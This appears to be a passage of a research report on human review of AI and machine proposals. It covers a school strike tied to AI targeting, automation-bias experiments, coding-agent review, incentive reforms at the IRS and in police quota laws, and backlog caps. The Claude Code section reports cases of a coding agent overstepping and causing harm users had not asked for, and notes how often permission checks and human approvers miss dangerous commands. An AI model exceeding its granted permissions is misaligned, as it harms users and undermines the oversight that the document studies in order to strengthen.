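In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, as quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and said the United States had acted recklessly. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. The mission had no access to the American target files, so it could infer that verification had failed but could not tell at which step.

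### Old data or a skipped check

One explanation of the strike is that people maintained the data badly. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who build target lists by hand for missing both small changes in satellite images and information anyone could find online. Even a list of Iranian businesses included the school. On this view, AI might have prevented the disaster, since software is good at comparing images and searching large amounts of text. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake.

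The history of the entry supports this view. Between 2019 and 2026 nobody was rushing to strike Minab, yet people who checked the site failed to correct the record. More time for review during the war would not have helped if reviewers had still relied on the same outdated file.

The other explanation is that the hurry to begin the war removed a check that would have caught the error. Cohen's sources said the databases contained warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders overrode the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

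If this is accurate, bad data explains how the school got on the list but not why it stayed there. A warning that a file is old is a reason to look at a recent image, even though it doesn't show that a building is a school. The UN mission thought the school was clearly identifiable, and Albergotti reports that the images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Commanders may have wanted to hit the base before the forces there could scatter, but the school building was not going to move, so they could have attacked the rest of the base and left that building out until somebody had looked at it.

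The account of the warnings makes tempo the better explanation for why the last check failed, but it comes from anonymous sources, and it is not clear how specific the warnings were. If the same general warning appeared on thousands of files, commanders could not have acted on it without postponing much of the campaign, and the neglected database would again be the main cause. A former Pentagon official offered the Associated Press another explanation, that the administration had cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians.

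AI's role is uncertain under either explanation. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision. But Klare also writes that it is unclear whether AI played a role. Albergotti's sources thought the site came from the old list that people had compiled. The leaked summary of the inquiry mentions reliance on AI without explaining what the AI did. It may have ranked the base as important, or officers may have assumed that Maven would flag an outdated entry. Or AI may only have made it practical to plan strikes on 1,000 targets for one day, in which case people made the mistake under pressure that came partly from the software.

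### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The military's records could answer much of this. They should show whether anyone reviewed the Minab entry in the 48 hours before the strike, how long the review took, and whether the reviewer saw a recent image. If a reviewer spent half an hour with a recent image and still approved the target, the tempo explanation is wrong. If nobody looked, or somebody approved the entry in seconds, the records would also need to show whether this was normal practice or an exception for the opening day.

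As a second test, investigators could count how many targets carried a warning and how often commanders overrode it. If commanders overrode nearly all the warnings on the first day but a much smaller share in later weeks, when they were striking about a third as many targets a day, haste would be the likely reason for the first-day overrides. A steady rate would suggest that commanders had learned to ignore warnings that appeared on almost every target.

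The Pentagon could also run an experiment in which analysts who do not know the case review the original Minab file mixed in with other files. Some would have five minutes per file and others an hour, and half of each group would also receive recent images. If extra time helped even the analysts who had only the old file, the pace of review mattered. If only those with recent images found the school, the state of the data mattered more. Analysts unfamiliar with the case may be difficult to find after so much news coverage.

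None of this would show how common such errors were. The New York Times and other outlets reported damage to civilian sites elsewhere in Iran. The UN mission also attributed a strike that killed 22 people at a sports hall in Lamerd to the United States, which denies carrying it out. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because a military that does not assess its strikes cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse. A random sample would give a first estimate. If investigators re-examined 300 of the 13,000 targets and found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 1%, which would still allow for up to 130 wrong targets.

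## Experiments and usage data: how people review machine proposals

The public doesn't know how long anyone spent on the Minab file. In experiments, researchers have given students, army cadets, pathologists and programmers proposals that the researchers knew were wrong, timed their reviews and counted how many people accepted them. Software companies also hold records of real approvals, but these seldom show which approvals were mistakes.

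### Machine advice on whether to shoot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play a drone operator. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants identified the missing symbol from memory, received a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, but participants did not know this.

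| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, and the experimenters had reminded them that a mistake could kill children. Participants who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answers at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers.

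Giving way may have been reasonable in the online experiment, because participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Someone who is right 65% of the time, and believes the robot is right 80% of the time, should expect the robot to be right in about two-thirds of their disagreements. Participants' mistake was to believe the robot was better without evidence, since nobody told them how they or the robot had scored. They also had nothing to check because the marked image was gone, so they were more like a reviewer who cannot open the file than one who doesn't bother to.

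Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, taught about 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by a few visible features, so they had something to check. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each plane, then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. They changed 23% of their answers, counting rounds in which the advice agreed with their first answer. The much higher rates given for the drone experiments exclude such rounds. When they are included, Holbrook's participants changed about 30% of their answers in the laboratory and 35% online.

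A little knowledge of AI seemed to make people more trusting. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. But many participants could barely do the task. In the untimed practice rounds, they got about 53% right, when guessing would have given 50%. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, so the experiment is better evidence about novices than about trained analysts.

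Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. The estimates were about 8% and 18% when the analysis counted only the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as practice scores.

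Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians. West Point teaches its students about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training may have helped, but there are other possible explanations. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, and people who can do a task need advice less. The adjustment should remove some of that difference, but the surveys were also three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

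Kahn and colleagues report that both groups showed aversion to algorithms, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. The figure probably exaggerates the aversion. It is based on about as many rounds as the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right.

People may resist a machine more when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, several participants wrote that a computer could not understand right and wrong, and none said they had followed the adviser blindly. But what people write about their reasoning is weak evidence of what influenced them. A targeting reviewer also has to settle a factual question first, such as who lives in a house, and may defer to a machine on that while distrusting its moral advice.

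### Haste and persuasive explanations

Time pressure is easier to study in medicine, where researchers can recruit people who do the work for a living. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates beside the images. In both rounds, they had a time limit for half of the images.

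The experts' estimates were more accurate overall with the AI, but about 7% of the time, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a bad AI estimate. The time limit made these errors larger, because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's number, but it did not make them more frequent. With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in frequency.

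Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied less. The AI offset some of the harm that the time limit did to experts working alone. A hospital that cannot give its pathologists more time may therefore still do better with the AI than without it, even if they rely on it too much.

Besides time, explanations can affect how people review AI proposals. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations (2026)* compared bare AI predictions with predictions that came with an explanation from a language model. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came in cases where the prediction was wrong, so the accuracy of their decisions barely changed. If insurance reviewers respond the same way, they will be less likely to reject a bad denial when it comes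 with fluent reasons.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers can miss rare problems even when they do not trust the machine at all. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This is called the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything learn to give up sooner, before they have looked everywhere the object might be.

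The effect matters for AI because a better model makes errors rarer. Yin and colleagues argued that reviewers have little incentive to look for rare errors. Wolfe's result suggests that even reviewers who do look will find a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation research which found that people accept more wrong advice from a system that is always highly accurate than from one whose accuracy varies.

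A better model can still leave fewer errors in total, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals and reviewers miss errors at the rates Wolfe's volunteers did. If 10% of the proposals are wrong, reviewers miss 16 of the 100 errors. If a better model is wrong only 1% of the time, they miss three of the ten errors, which is almost twice the rate.

The gain disappears if the organisation uses the better model to make ten times as many proposals. There are then 100 errors again, and reviewers miss 30 instead of 16, even if they have as much time for each proposal as before. The exact rates will differ for debt notices or medical files, which people read rather than scan for a shape. One argument for planting known errors in the queue is that reviewers would see errors more often.

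### Programmers who felt sure

An error can also escape a reviewer who is making an effort. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent, an AI program that writes and changes code on its own. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a test the participant could see in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions.

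Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. The table shows how far they got with the hidden defects.

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required test | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
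| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two by a different route, such as reading the code directly.

In one task, the agent wrote a program to add up a customer's charges, but the program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not reveal this. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have produced a balance of zero but didn't. To find the defect, participants had to think of what might be wrong, and most failures occurred because they didn't. In five cases, the participant had the revealing result on the screen and did not recognise it.

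Unlike Cigna's doctors, who seem to have been rubber-stamping, these reviewers were checking the work, and a manager who looked at their activity would see tests, questions and several minutes of effort. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defects they found, so the difference is not a reliable guide to how much more they would catch if they had longer.

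An obvious failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after code that had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Feedback may also have helped. Participants saw their results halfway through, and their success with hidden defects rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, though practice could also explain the rise.

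The agent's first attempt was faulty in four of the six tasks, far more often than a professional would tolerate. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). If this applies to code, people supervising a better agent would miss a larger share of its defects. On the other hand, one participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant, so people may check more carefully in real work.

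### Careers, quotas and superiors

None of these experiments gave participants a reason to prefer approval. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for finishing the survey, whatever they answered. They could not win a promotion by identifying more enemy planes, and no superior was demanding more targets. A Colombian colonel faced both pressures, and the evidence from Colombia suggests that they matter far more than a few seconds of thinking time.

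Laboratory experiments also leave out safeguards against error. A pathologist can ask a colleague for a second opinion and may have to defend the diagnosis in court. A targeting analyst may know the area well. Real reviewers could therefore do better or worse than volunteers, depending on what their organisation rewards.

Kahn and colleagues identify another gap, the effect of an army's procedures. If those procedures tell staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from following orders, not from bias in the person at the screen. The researchers suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. The officers who described Lavender said they had received such an instruction, so a test of individual judgement would have missed what they considered the cause.

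The experiments also lacked a queue. Rosbach's pathologists had 20 images to assess however quickly they worked. The studies test haste, rarity and trust separately, but none measures throughput pressure as a whole. The time limits may also be generous. In an experiment on lawsuits that the defendant had not answered, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments (2026)* allowed participants ten minutes per case because they were inexperienced. Court staff typically spend about four minutes.

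### What a 97% approval rate means

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command that could delete files or send data elsewhere, which creates a large record of approvals in ordinary work. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

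The approval rate alone can't show that this is happening. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 970. A careless reviewer who rejects 30 harmless requests because they look unfamiliar also approves 970, including every dangerous one. Both approve 97% of requests, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

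Anthropic ran a test that provided this knowledge. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. A reviewer who rejected dangerous requests at that rate would catch about four of the 30 in the example.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, as could a growing belief that every request is safe. The people who reach 50 requests may also be the ones who click through without reading.

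The testers may have been careless because they worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, or more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. An earlier version of the check, in a previous Anthropic test, missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the company's agent had overstepped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

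The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work, so they do not approve everything by reflex. But a plan is easier to judge than a line of shell code, and it doesn't interrupt the work as a permission request does. Rejecting a plan may also express a preference about the work more than a worry about safety. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person approving an agent's actions is usually also waiting for the result. Such a user has a reason to click "approve"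 even without pressure from a manager or a quota. At some point, 62% of users have bypassed the requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

Checking the finished code instead may be no easier. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software (2026)* cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. If a colleague can review 300 lines an hour, 15,000 lines would take 50 hours, more than a normal working week. Another developer in the same study described a backlog of changes waiting for review.

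### Bug reports and rushed repairs

When the maintainers of curl received too many AI-generated security reports, they tried to reduce the number rather than approve them. According to LWN, a news site that covers open-source software, Stenberg first made people who reported a security flaw declare whether they had used AI. That worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day, and shaming them in public helped only somewhat. In January 2026, the maintainers received seven reports within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. They decided to end the rewards for reporting flaws that month. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes their explanation that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

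Curl's maintainers had little to gain from accepting a false report. They would have had to pay the sender and change code that billions of devices run, and nobody was judging them by the number of flaws they confirmed. The excess of reports exhausted them and led them to stop paying for reports, but there is no sign that it lowered their standard of proof. This is one project with an unusually committed leader, but it fits the theory that reviewers with too many proposals to check approve more of them when approving is easier or better rewarded than rejecting.

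Refusing all AI-assisted reports would have excluded useful ones. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The curl project instead stopped paying for reports, so people who wanted to help could still submit them.

Organisations that use software face the opposite incentive, because attackers may exploit a known flaw before the organisations repair it. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the race to repair flaws found by AI can itself cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the National Security Agency's outage in November 2026. Microsoft also had an outage that month but said AI had not caused it, and the government saw no sign that the month's outages were linked.

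The case that hurried repairs caused the whole cluster is therefore weak, though there is official support for that explanation of one outage. Even then, the hurry may have been justified, because an extra week of testing might have prevented the outage but would also have given attackers another week. The public notices outages more readily than the break-ins that quick repairs prevent. Records of how long each organisation tested its repairs before and after AI began finding so many flaws would show whether testing had become shorter.

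## Institutional designs that change what is counted and rewarded

The curl project changed what outsiders gained by sending in a report. An organisation can also change what its own staff gain by acting on a proposal. The simplest way is to stop judging them by a count. If the count was causing bad actions, removing it should reduce them. Some before-and-after evidence comes from a Colombian military directive, an American tax law and a group of state laws on police quotas.

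### Colombia ranks captures above kills

The Colombian army put part of its body count policy in writing. Human Rights Watch (2017) found a directive setting the conditions for a distinguished service award, signed by General Martín Orlando Carreño, who commanded the army in 2003 and 2004. To qualify, brigade commanders had to report at least 150 enemy fighters killed and another 500 captured. A lieutenant imprisoned for multiple killings named the award as one of his reasons for committing them.

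In November 2007, the military command issued a directive that made demobilisations, in which fighters give themselves up, count for more than captures, and captures for more than kills.

Killings had been rising until then. In figures published by Amnesty International (2021), killings and disappearances attributed to the armed forces rose from 218 in 2004–05 to 287 in 2006–07. By Acemoglu and colleagues' averages, incidents with false positives were later about 95% less frequent, in 2009 and 2010, than between 2003 and 2008.

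The directive does not fully explain that fall. Most of the men from Soacha disappeared in 2008, when the new ranking was already in force, so the ranking did not stop the killings by itself. The dismissals and new prosecution unit that followed may explain much of the fall.

The defence ministry had made other changes in 2007. A US embassy cable from January 2008, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, lists a committee to monitor human rights, restrictions on networks of informers, and support for civilian investigators of combat kills. According to the cable, the ministry "will" revise its criteria for evaluating performance, so officers may still have faced some of the old criteria after the official ranking changed. Later that year, a United Nations official told the US Embassy in Bogotá (2008) that preliminary reports showed the reforms might be having an impact.

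Monthly figures for the period between the directive and the scandal would be the best test. If killings fell sharply in those months, the dismissals could not be the cause, though the civilian investigators still could be.

Another advantage of the new ranking is that a false capture does less harm than a false kill. Officers can inflate their captures by arresting innocent people, but a judge can release the people arrested, and they can testify about what happened. Surrenders can be faked too, and prosecutors later accused officials of staging the surrender of a FARC unit in 2006 with people who were not guerrillas. An organisation that expects some cheating should therefore prefer a count whose false entries it can discover and undo.

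### The American tax agency

In September 1997, taxpayers and employees of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, told a Senate committee about abusive tax collection. Employees also said that managers judged them by enforcement statistics. The IRS's *Statistics and Program Evaluations* (1997) replied that the agency collected "statistics of every kind", but did not use them to evaluate staff.

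The practice was already illegal, and senior managers had to certify every quarter that it was not happening. They reported few violations in 1996 and 1997. But GAO's *IRS Personnel Administration* (1998), an audit by the investigative office of Congress, estimated that 9% of workers had received evaluations that broke the agency's guidance. About 75% of front-line staff thought managers took enforcement results into account, according to Government Executive's *IRS managers said to misuse performance measures* (1998).

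Some of those employees may have been wrong about their manager, but people respond to what they think their manager wants, so the belief could have affected far more cases than you would expect from the 9% figure. An auditor who read only the evaluations would have missed that belief.

Congress passed a stronger version in 1998. Section 1204 of the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act forbids managers to evaluate staff by enforcement results, such as taxes collected or property seized, or to suggest numerical goals for those results. Managers must rate employees on whether they treat taxpayers fairly, and must still certify their own compliance each quarter. A manager may read an individual case and judge whether the employee handled it well. In September 2024 the ban covered 37,062 people, made up of staff who use judgement in enforcing tax law and the managers above them.

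The law also requires a yearly check by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which is independent of the IRS. For TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025), auditors used software to search 3,598 evaluations for risky terms such as "levy" and "seizure". They read the 766 passages it found and identified no violations. Audits for the fiscal years 2021 to 2023 had found 12, 13 and 7 violations, respectively.

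The clean result applies only to the appeals office, the taxpayer advocate's office and the division for tax-exempt and government bodies, which together employ 11% of the people covered by the ban. This part of the audit did not cover the Small Business/Self-Employed Division, which employs half of those people and does much of the collection work. A search of written evaluations also can't detect spoken remarks.

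The quarterly certificates remain unreliable. In fiscal 2024, managers gave 874 answers that indicated a possible violation, but only six had a matching report. The IRS said that most of the others came from managers who had misunderstood the questions. That is plausible, but a form that so many managers misread cannot reliably identify actual violations. The agency agreed to reword the form.

### Did the tax law go too far?

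IRS enforcement fell steeply around the time of the reform, and critics blamed the new law. Over about four years, levies (seizures of wages or bank balances) fell by 84% and seizures of property such as houses and cars by 98%. Face-to-face audits halved, from 775,000 in fiscal 1996 to 392,000 in fiscal 1999.

Staff shortages explain some of this. GAO's *Tax Administration* reports that the number of tax returns rose by 10% between 1995 and 2001 while IRS staffing fell by 14%, and by more in compliance and collection. But cuts of that size cannot alone explain why seizures nearly stopped.

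Section 1203 of the same law is a more likely cause. It lists ten acts for which the IRS is to fire an employee, most of which involve mistreating taxpayers, according to GAO's *IRS' Efforts to Evaluate the Section 1203 Process for Employee Misconduct* (2004). Officers now risked much more by seizing a house than by leaving it alone, because a seizure could lead to an accusation of one of those acts. The blame was again unequal, but here it discouraged officers from acting.

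The IRS had also replaced a mission statement about collecting tax at the least cost with one about customer service, according to GAO's *IRS Employee Evaluations* (1999). Some of the fall was intended, because the reform gave the agency a mandate to rely less on liens, levies and seizures (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2015).

So many things changed at once that it is impossible to say how much of the fall came from removing the count. It is also unclear how much of the lost enforcement was worth having. GAO's *IRS Seizures* (1999) concluded that the IRS needed the power to seize property but had a mixed record of using it against the worst offenders.

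Enforcement revenue reached a record $98.7 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the Journal of Accountancy, even though the section 1204 ban was still in force. Much of the growth in collection came from automated notices that the IRS had restarted after the pandemic. The ban does not restrain these notices, because it governs how employees are evaluated and the notices are sent by software.

The IRS still measures productivity, but above the level of the individual examiner. TIGTA (2025) reports that the division for large businesses monitors productivity to help select the most productive returns to examine. This lets the IRS learn which kinds of case are worth pursuing without rewarding an examiner for finding that a particular taxpayer owes more.

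### Police quotas and their substitutes

At least 22 American states have restricted police quotas for tickets, stops or arrests. *The Effect of Police Quota Laws* (Edwards and Rushin, 2024) studied state patrols in Illinois, Michigan, Rhode Island and Tennessee, which all restricted ticket quotas between 2010 and 2015. It compared the change in each patrol's behaviour with the change over the same period in six states without such a law.

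The bans did not reduce ticketing. The share of traffic stops that ended in a ticket rose by five to seven percentage points relative to the comparison states, from a base of about 44%. The number of tickets also rose, but the size of that increase is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from 54 to 391 per county per month depending on the statistical method.

The quality of stops may have improved. Officers normally found contraband, such as drugs, in about six of every 1,000 stops, and the bans in Illinois and Rhode Island were associated with three to five more per 1,000. Edwards and Rushin suggest that officers were choosing more worthwhile stops. But the contraband rate is per stop, not per search, so it would also rise if officers searched more cars.

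In New York City, a 2010 state law extended an older ban on ticket quotas to arrests and pedestrian stops. The number of stops hardly changed for more than a year, then fell sharply in 2012 and 2013, during mass protests and a federal lawsuit over the police department's stop-and-frisk policy. Public and legal pressure seems to have reduced stops much more than the quota law did.

An important weakness of the study is that Edwards and Rushin could not establish how much the patrols had used quotas before the bans. In a 2017 survey they cite, 37% of American police officers said their department had arrest or ticket quotas, most of them informal. A ban cannot change much in a patrol that had no quota or only an unwritten one.

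The laws also left supervisors plenty of room, as the table shows.

| State | What the law forbids | What supervisors can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Comparing officers by number of tickets | Count stops, arrests and written warnings |
| Michigan | Requiring a set number of tickets | Use tickets in a wider score |
| Rhode Island | Quotas for traffic stops, arrests and tickets | Use the numbers, if they are not the only measure |
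| Tennessee | Judging officers solely by a set number of tickets | Use tickets as one measure among several |
| New York | Penalising officers for missing a set number of tickets, arrests or stops | Ask for more activity without naming a number |

Sparta, Illinois, gave police officers two points for a ticket and one for a warning, and required 82 points a month from the day shift. The state's supreme court ruled the ticket points illegal, but a department could probably keep such a system if it awarded points for arrests instead. New York's police department told supervisors to set "performance goals", which a federal judge found hard to distinguish from quotas.

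Supervisors can also publish every officer's figures and let officers compete. Edwards and Rushin suggest that this may produce more tickets than a quota would. An officer who usually writes 30 tickets a month could stop at eight if that were the quota, but would always have a reason to write one more when competing with colleagues. In 2021, New Jersey banned using arrest or ticket numbers in any evaluation of officers, and banned posting them in police stations to create competition.

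Most states rely on officers or their unions to enforce the ban on quotas by suing, and few do. Ohio's new law instead tells the attorney general to investigate anonymous complaints and order departments to stop using quotas, according to Particle.news' *Ohio’s Ban on Police Ticket and Arrest Quotas Takes Effect*. Anonymity should help, because the person best placed to report a quota usually works for the supervisor who set it.

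### What to count instead

One alternative is the reversal rate, the share of decisions that somebody later overturns. It is easy to collect and relies on an outsider's judgement, but it can reflect procedural errors rather than poor decisions. New York police issued about 98,000 civil tickets in a recent year, and hearing officers threw out 47% of them. Feuerherd (2026), in *As NYPD cracked down on quality-of-life violations*, reports that the vast majority failed because of defects in the ticket or its delivery, which officials linked to the department's practice of writing tickets by hand. A commander judged by this rate could lower it by buying printers, without officers getting any better at deciding whom to ticket.

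Reversal rates also depend on who appeals. A unit can lower its rate by making appeals harder or by acting against people who are unlikely to appeal. The measure is almost useless for a targeting unit, because the people killed in its strikes can't appeal.

A sampled error rate avoids this problem. Someone outside the unit re-examines a random sample of its decisions, preferably without knowing what the unit decided. The unit can still cheat if it learns in advance which cases are in the sample or persuades the auditor to accept a loose definition of a correct decision. An auditor who uses the same evidence as the first reviewer will also repeat some of the same mistakes. For example, an auditor who reread only the Minab file would have approved the school as part of a naval base.

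The sample has to include rejections as well as approvals. Otherwise, a reviewer could score almost perfectly by approving only the most obvious cases and rejecting everything else.

Small samples are a poor way to compare individuals. A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time will usually have between one and nine errors in a sample of 50, so a ranking of equally careful reviewers would reflect luck. The error rate is more useful for a whole unit, or for an individual over a long period.

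The third option is to give reviewers credit for justified rejections, which would offset the rewards for approval. But reviewers could then earn credit by rejecting easy cases. If their unit also sets the AI's threshold, it can loosen the threshold to create more easy cases. In the earlier screening example, a looser threshold raised the number of false alarms from 990 to 4,950, so reviewers could have earned five times as much credit for rejecting names that should not have been flagged.

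It would be safer to give reviewers equal credit for correct approvals and correct rejections in a random sample, and to let someone outside the unit set the threshold. The organisation could also add planted errors to the sample.

### Numbers for a unit that reviews AI proposals

An organisation can control who sees the total number of actions and what appears beside it, but hiding the total from everyone is impractical. A commander who plans strikes needs to know how many there will be, and a benefits agency has to forecast its spending.

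| Number | Who should see it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals and wrong rejections in a random sample | Commander and reviewers' manager | Judging the unit |
| Share of planted errors caught | Reviewers' manager | Finding fatigue or gaps in training |
| Reviewer time available per proposal | Commander | Noticing when reviewers have to hurry |
| Total actions, with an estimate of how many were wrong | Commander | Planning |
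| Approvals by each reviewer | Outside auditor | Finding rubber-stamping |

If a unit approves 2,000 proposals in a month and an outside check of 100 of them finds ten mistakes, the commander should report that about 200 of the approvals were probably wrong, and that the true number could be between about 100 and 350. Including this estimate beside the total makes the total look less like an achievement.

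These arrangements will fail if superiors can still demand a bigger total, as they reportedly did in Colombia and Gaza. The ban therefore has to cover everyone who can ask for more, as section 1204 does by forbidding managers even to suggest a goal. It also has to cover contractors such as WISeR's, whose income depends on refusals regardless of how they evaluate their staff.

Software that shows reviewers a running tally of their approvals, or their rank among colleagues, has much the same effect as the figures New Jersey removed from its police station walls.

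### Would people stop working?

Managers often object that without output measures they can't tell who is working. According to McDowell News' *The Truth Behind Ticket Quotas*, the Central Ohio Chiefs Association said that under a quota ban, a supervisor who spoke to an officer about making no arrests all year could be accused of imposing a quota. The near disappearance of IRS seizures suggests that a whole organisation can become similarly inactive, although the threat of dismissal probably contributed to the decline.

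A supervisor could treat a low count as a reason to look at the officer's work, without treating it as proof of idleness. The officer may have a quiet beat or settle disputes without arresting anyone. But if officers learn that making fewer than ten arrests leads to an inspection, ten becomes the quota. New York's police department created a similar effect by advising supervisors to discipline officers whose numbers were unreasonably low. Inspecting officers at random, including busy ones, would avoid setting such a minimum.

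Idleness is easier to detect among people who review AI proposals, because the work comes to them. A manager can count completed reviews, weighting approvals and rejections equally, to identify idle reviewers without rewarding them for approving. Reviewers can still raise their count by rushing, so the manager has to read it alongside the sampled error rate. Wrong rejections in the sample would also show whether the unit had become too timid, which the IRS could not learn from the number of houses it seized.

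## Institutional designs that match output to checking capacity

A reviewer with no incentive to approve a bad proposal may still miss its flaws in a four-minute review. Organisations therefore need both better metrics and a way to keep the number of actions within what people can check. The designs below range from limits on proposals to laws that require human oversight.

### Caps and lapse rules

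An organisation whose 12 reviewers can properly complete 144 checks a day could cap its actions at 144 a day. Naito proposes capping the reviewers' time instead. For example, a patent office might limit its examiners to a combined 100 hours of review a week. If the applications are harder than expected, the examiners finish fewer that week but don't have to hurry. The office would use its own records to find the workload at which errors start to rise, and stay below it.

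A cap on daily reviews helps keep each check thorough, but it doesn't stop the backlog from growing. If 1,000 proposals arrive each day, 856 go unchecked, and after ten days the 12 reviewers would need 59 working days to clear the backlog. Naito shows that if submissions keep growing by a steady percentage, the office can keep its backlog within bounds only by admitting an ever smaller share of them.

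A lapse rule clears the backlog by letting unchecked proposals expire. If each proposal lasts one day, the reviewers examine the 144 that rank highest, and the other 856 expire that night without any action. The software can propose the same name again the next day if the evidence still supports it. Robodebt had the opposite default, under which a debt went ahead unless the recipient disproved it.

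Letting an unchecked proposal lapse is only sometimes the safer default. It protects someone flagged by a program as possibly owing money, but it hurts a patient whose request for treatment expires unread. An insurer should therefore let proposed denials lapse, so that the patient gets the treatment unless somebody has checked the reasons for refusing it.

The main objection is that many of the lapsed proposals would have been right. If one in ten is wrong, the organisation gives up about 770 correct actions a day to avoid 86 wrong ones. That is easy to accept for air strikes on homes, but not for visits to children who may be in danger. An agency that makes such visits needs more reviewers instead of a cap.

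An organisation that runs its own software can enforce a cap by raising the program's threshold, but limiting outsiders is harder. The European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, and applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. The US patent office adopted a limit of 25 claims per application in 2007, then withdrew it in 2009 after a legal challenge. In Naito's simulation, which uses assumed numbers, combining a cap with limits on submitters delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone.

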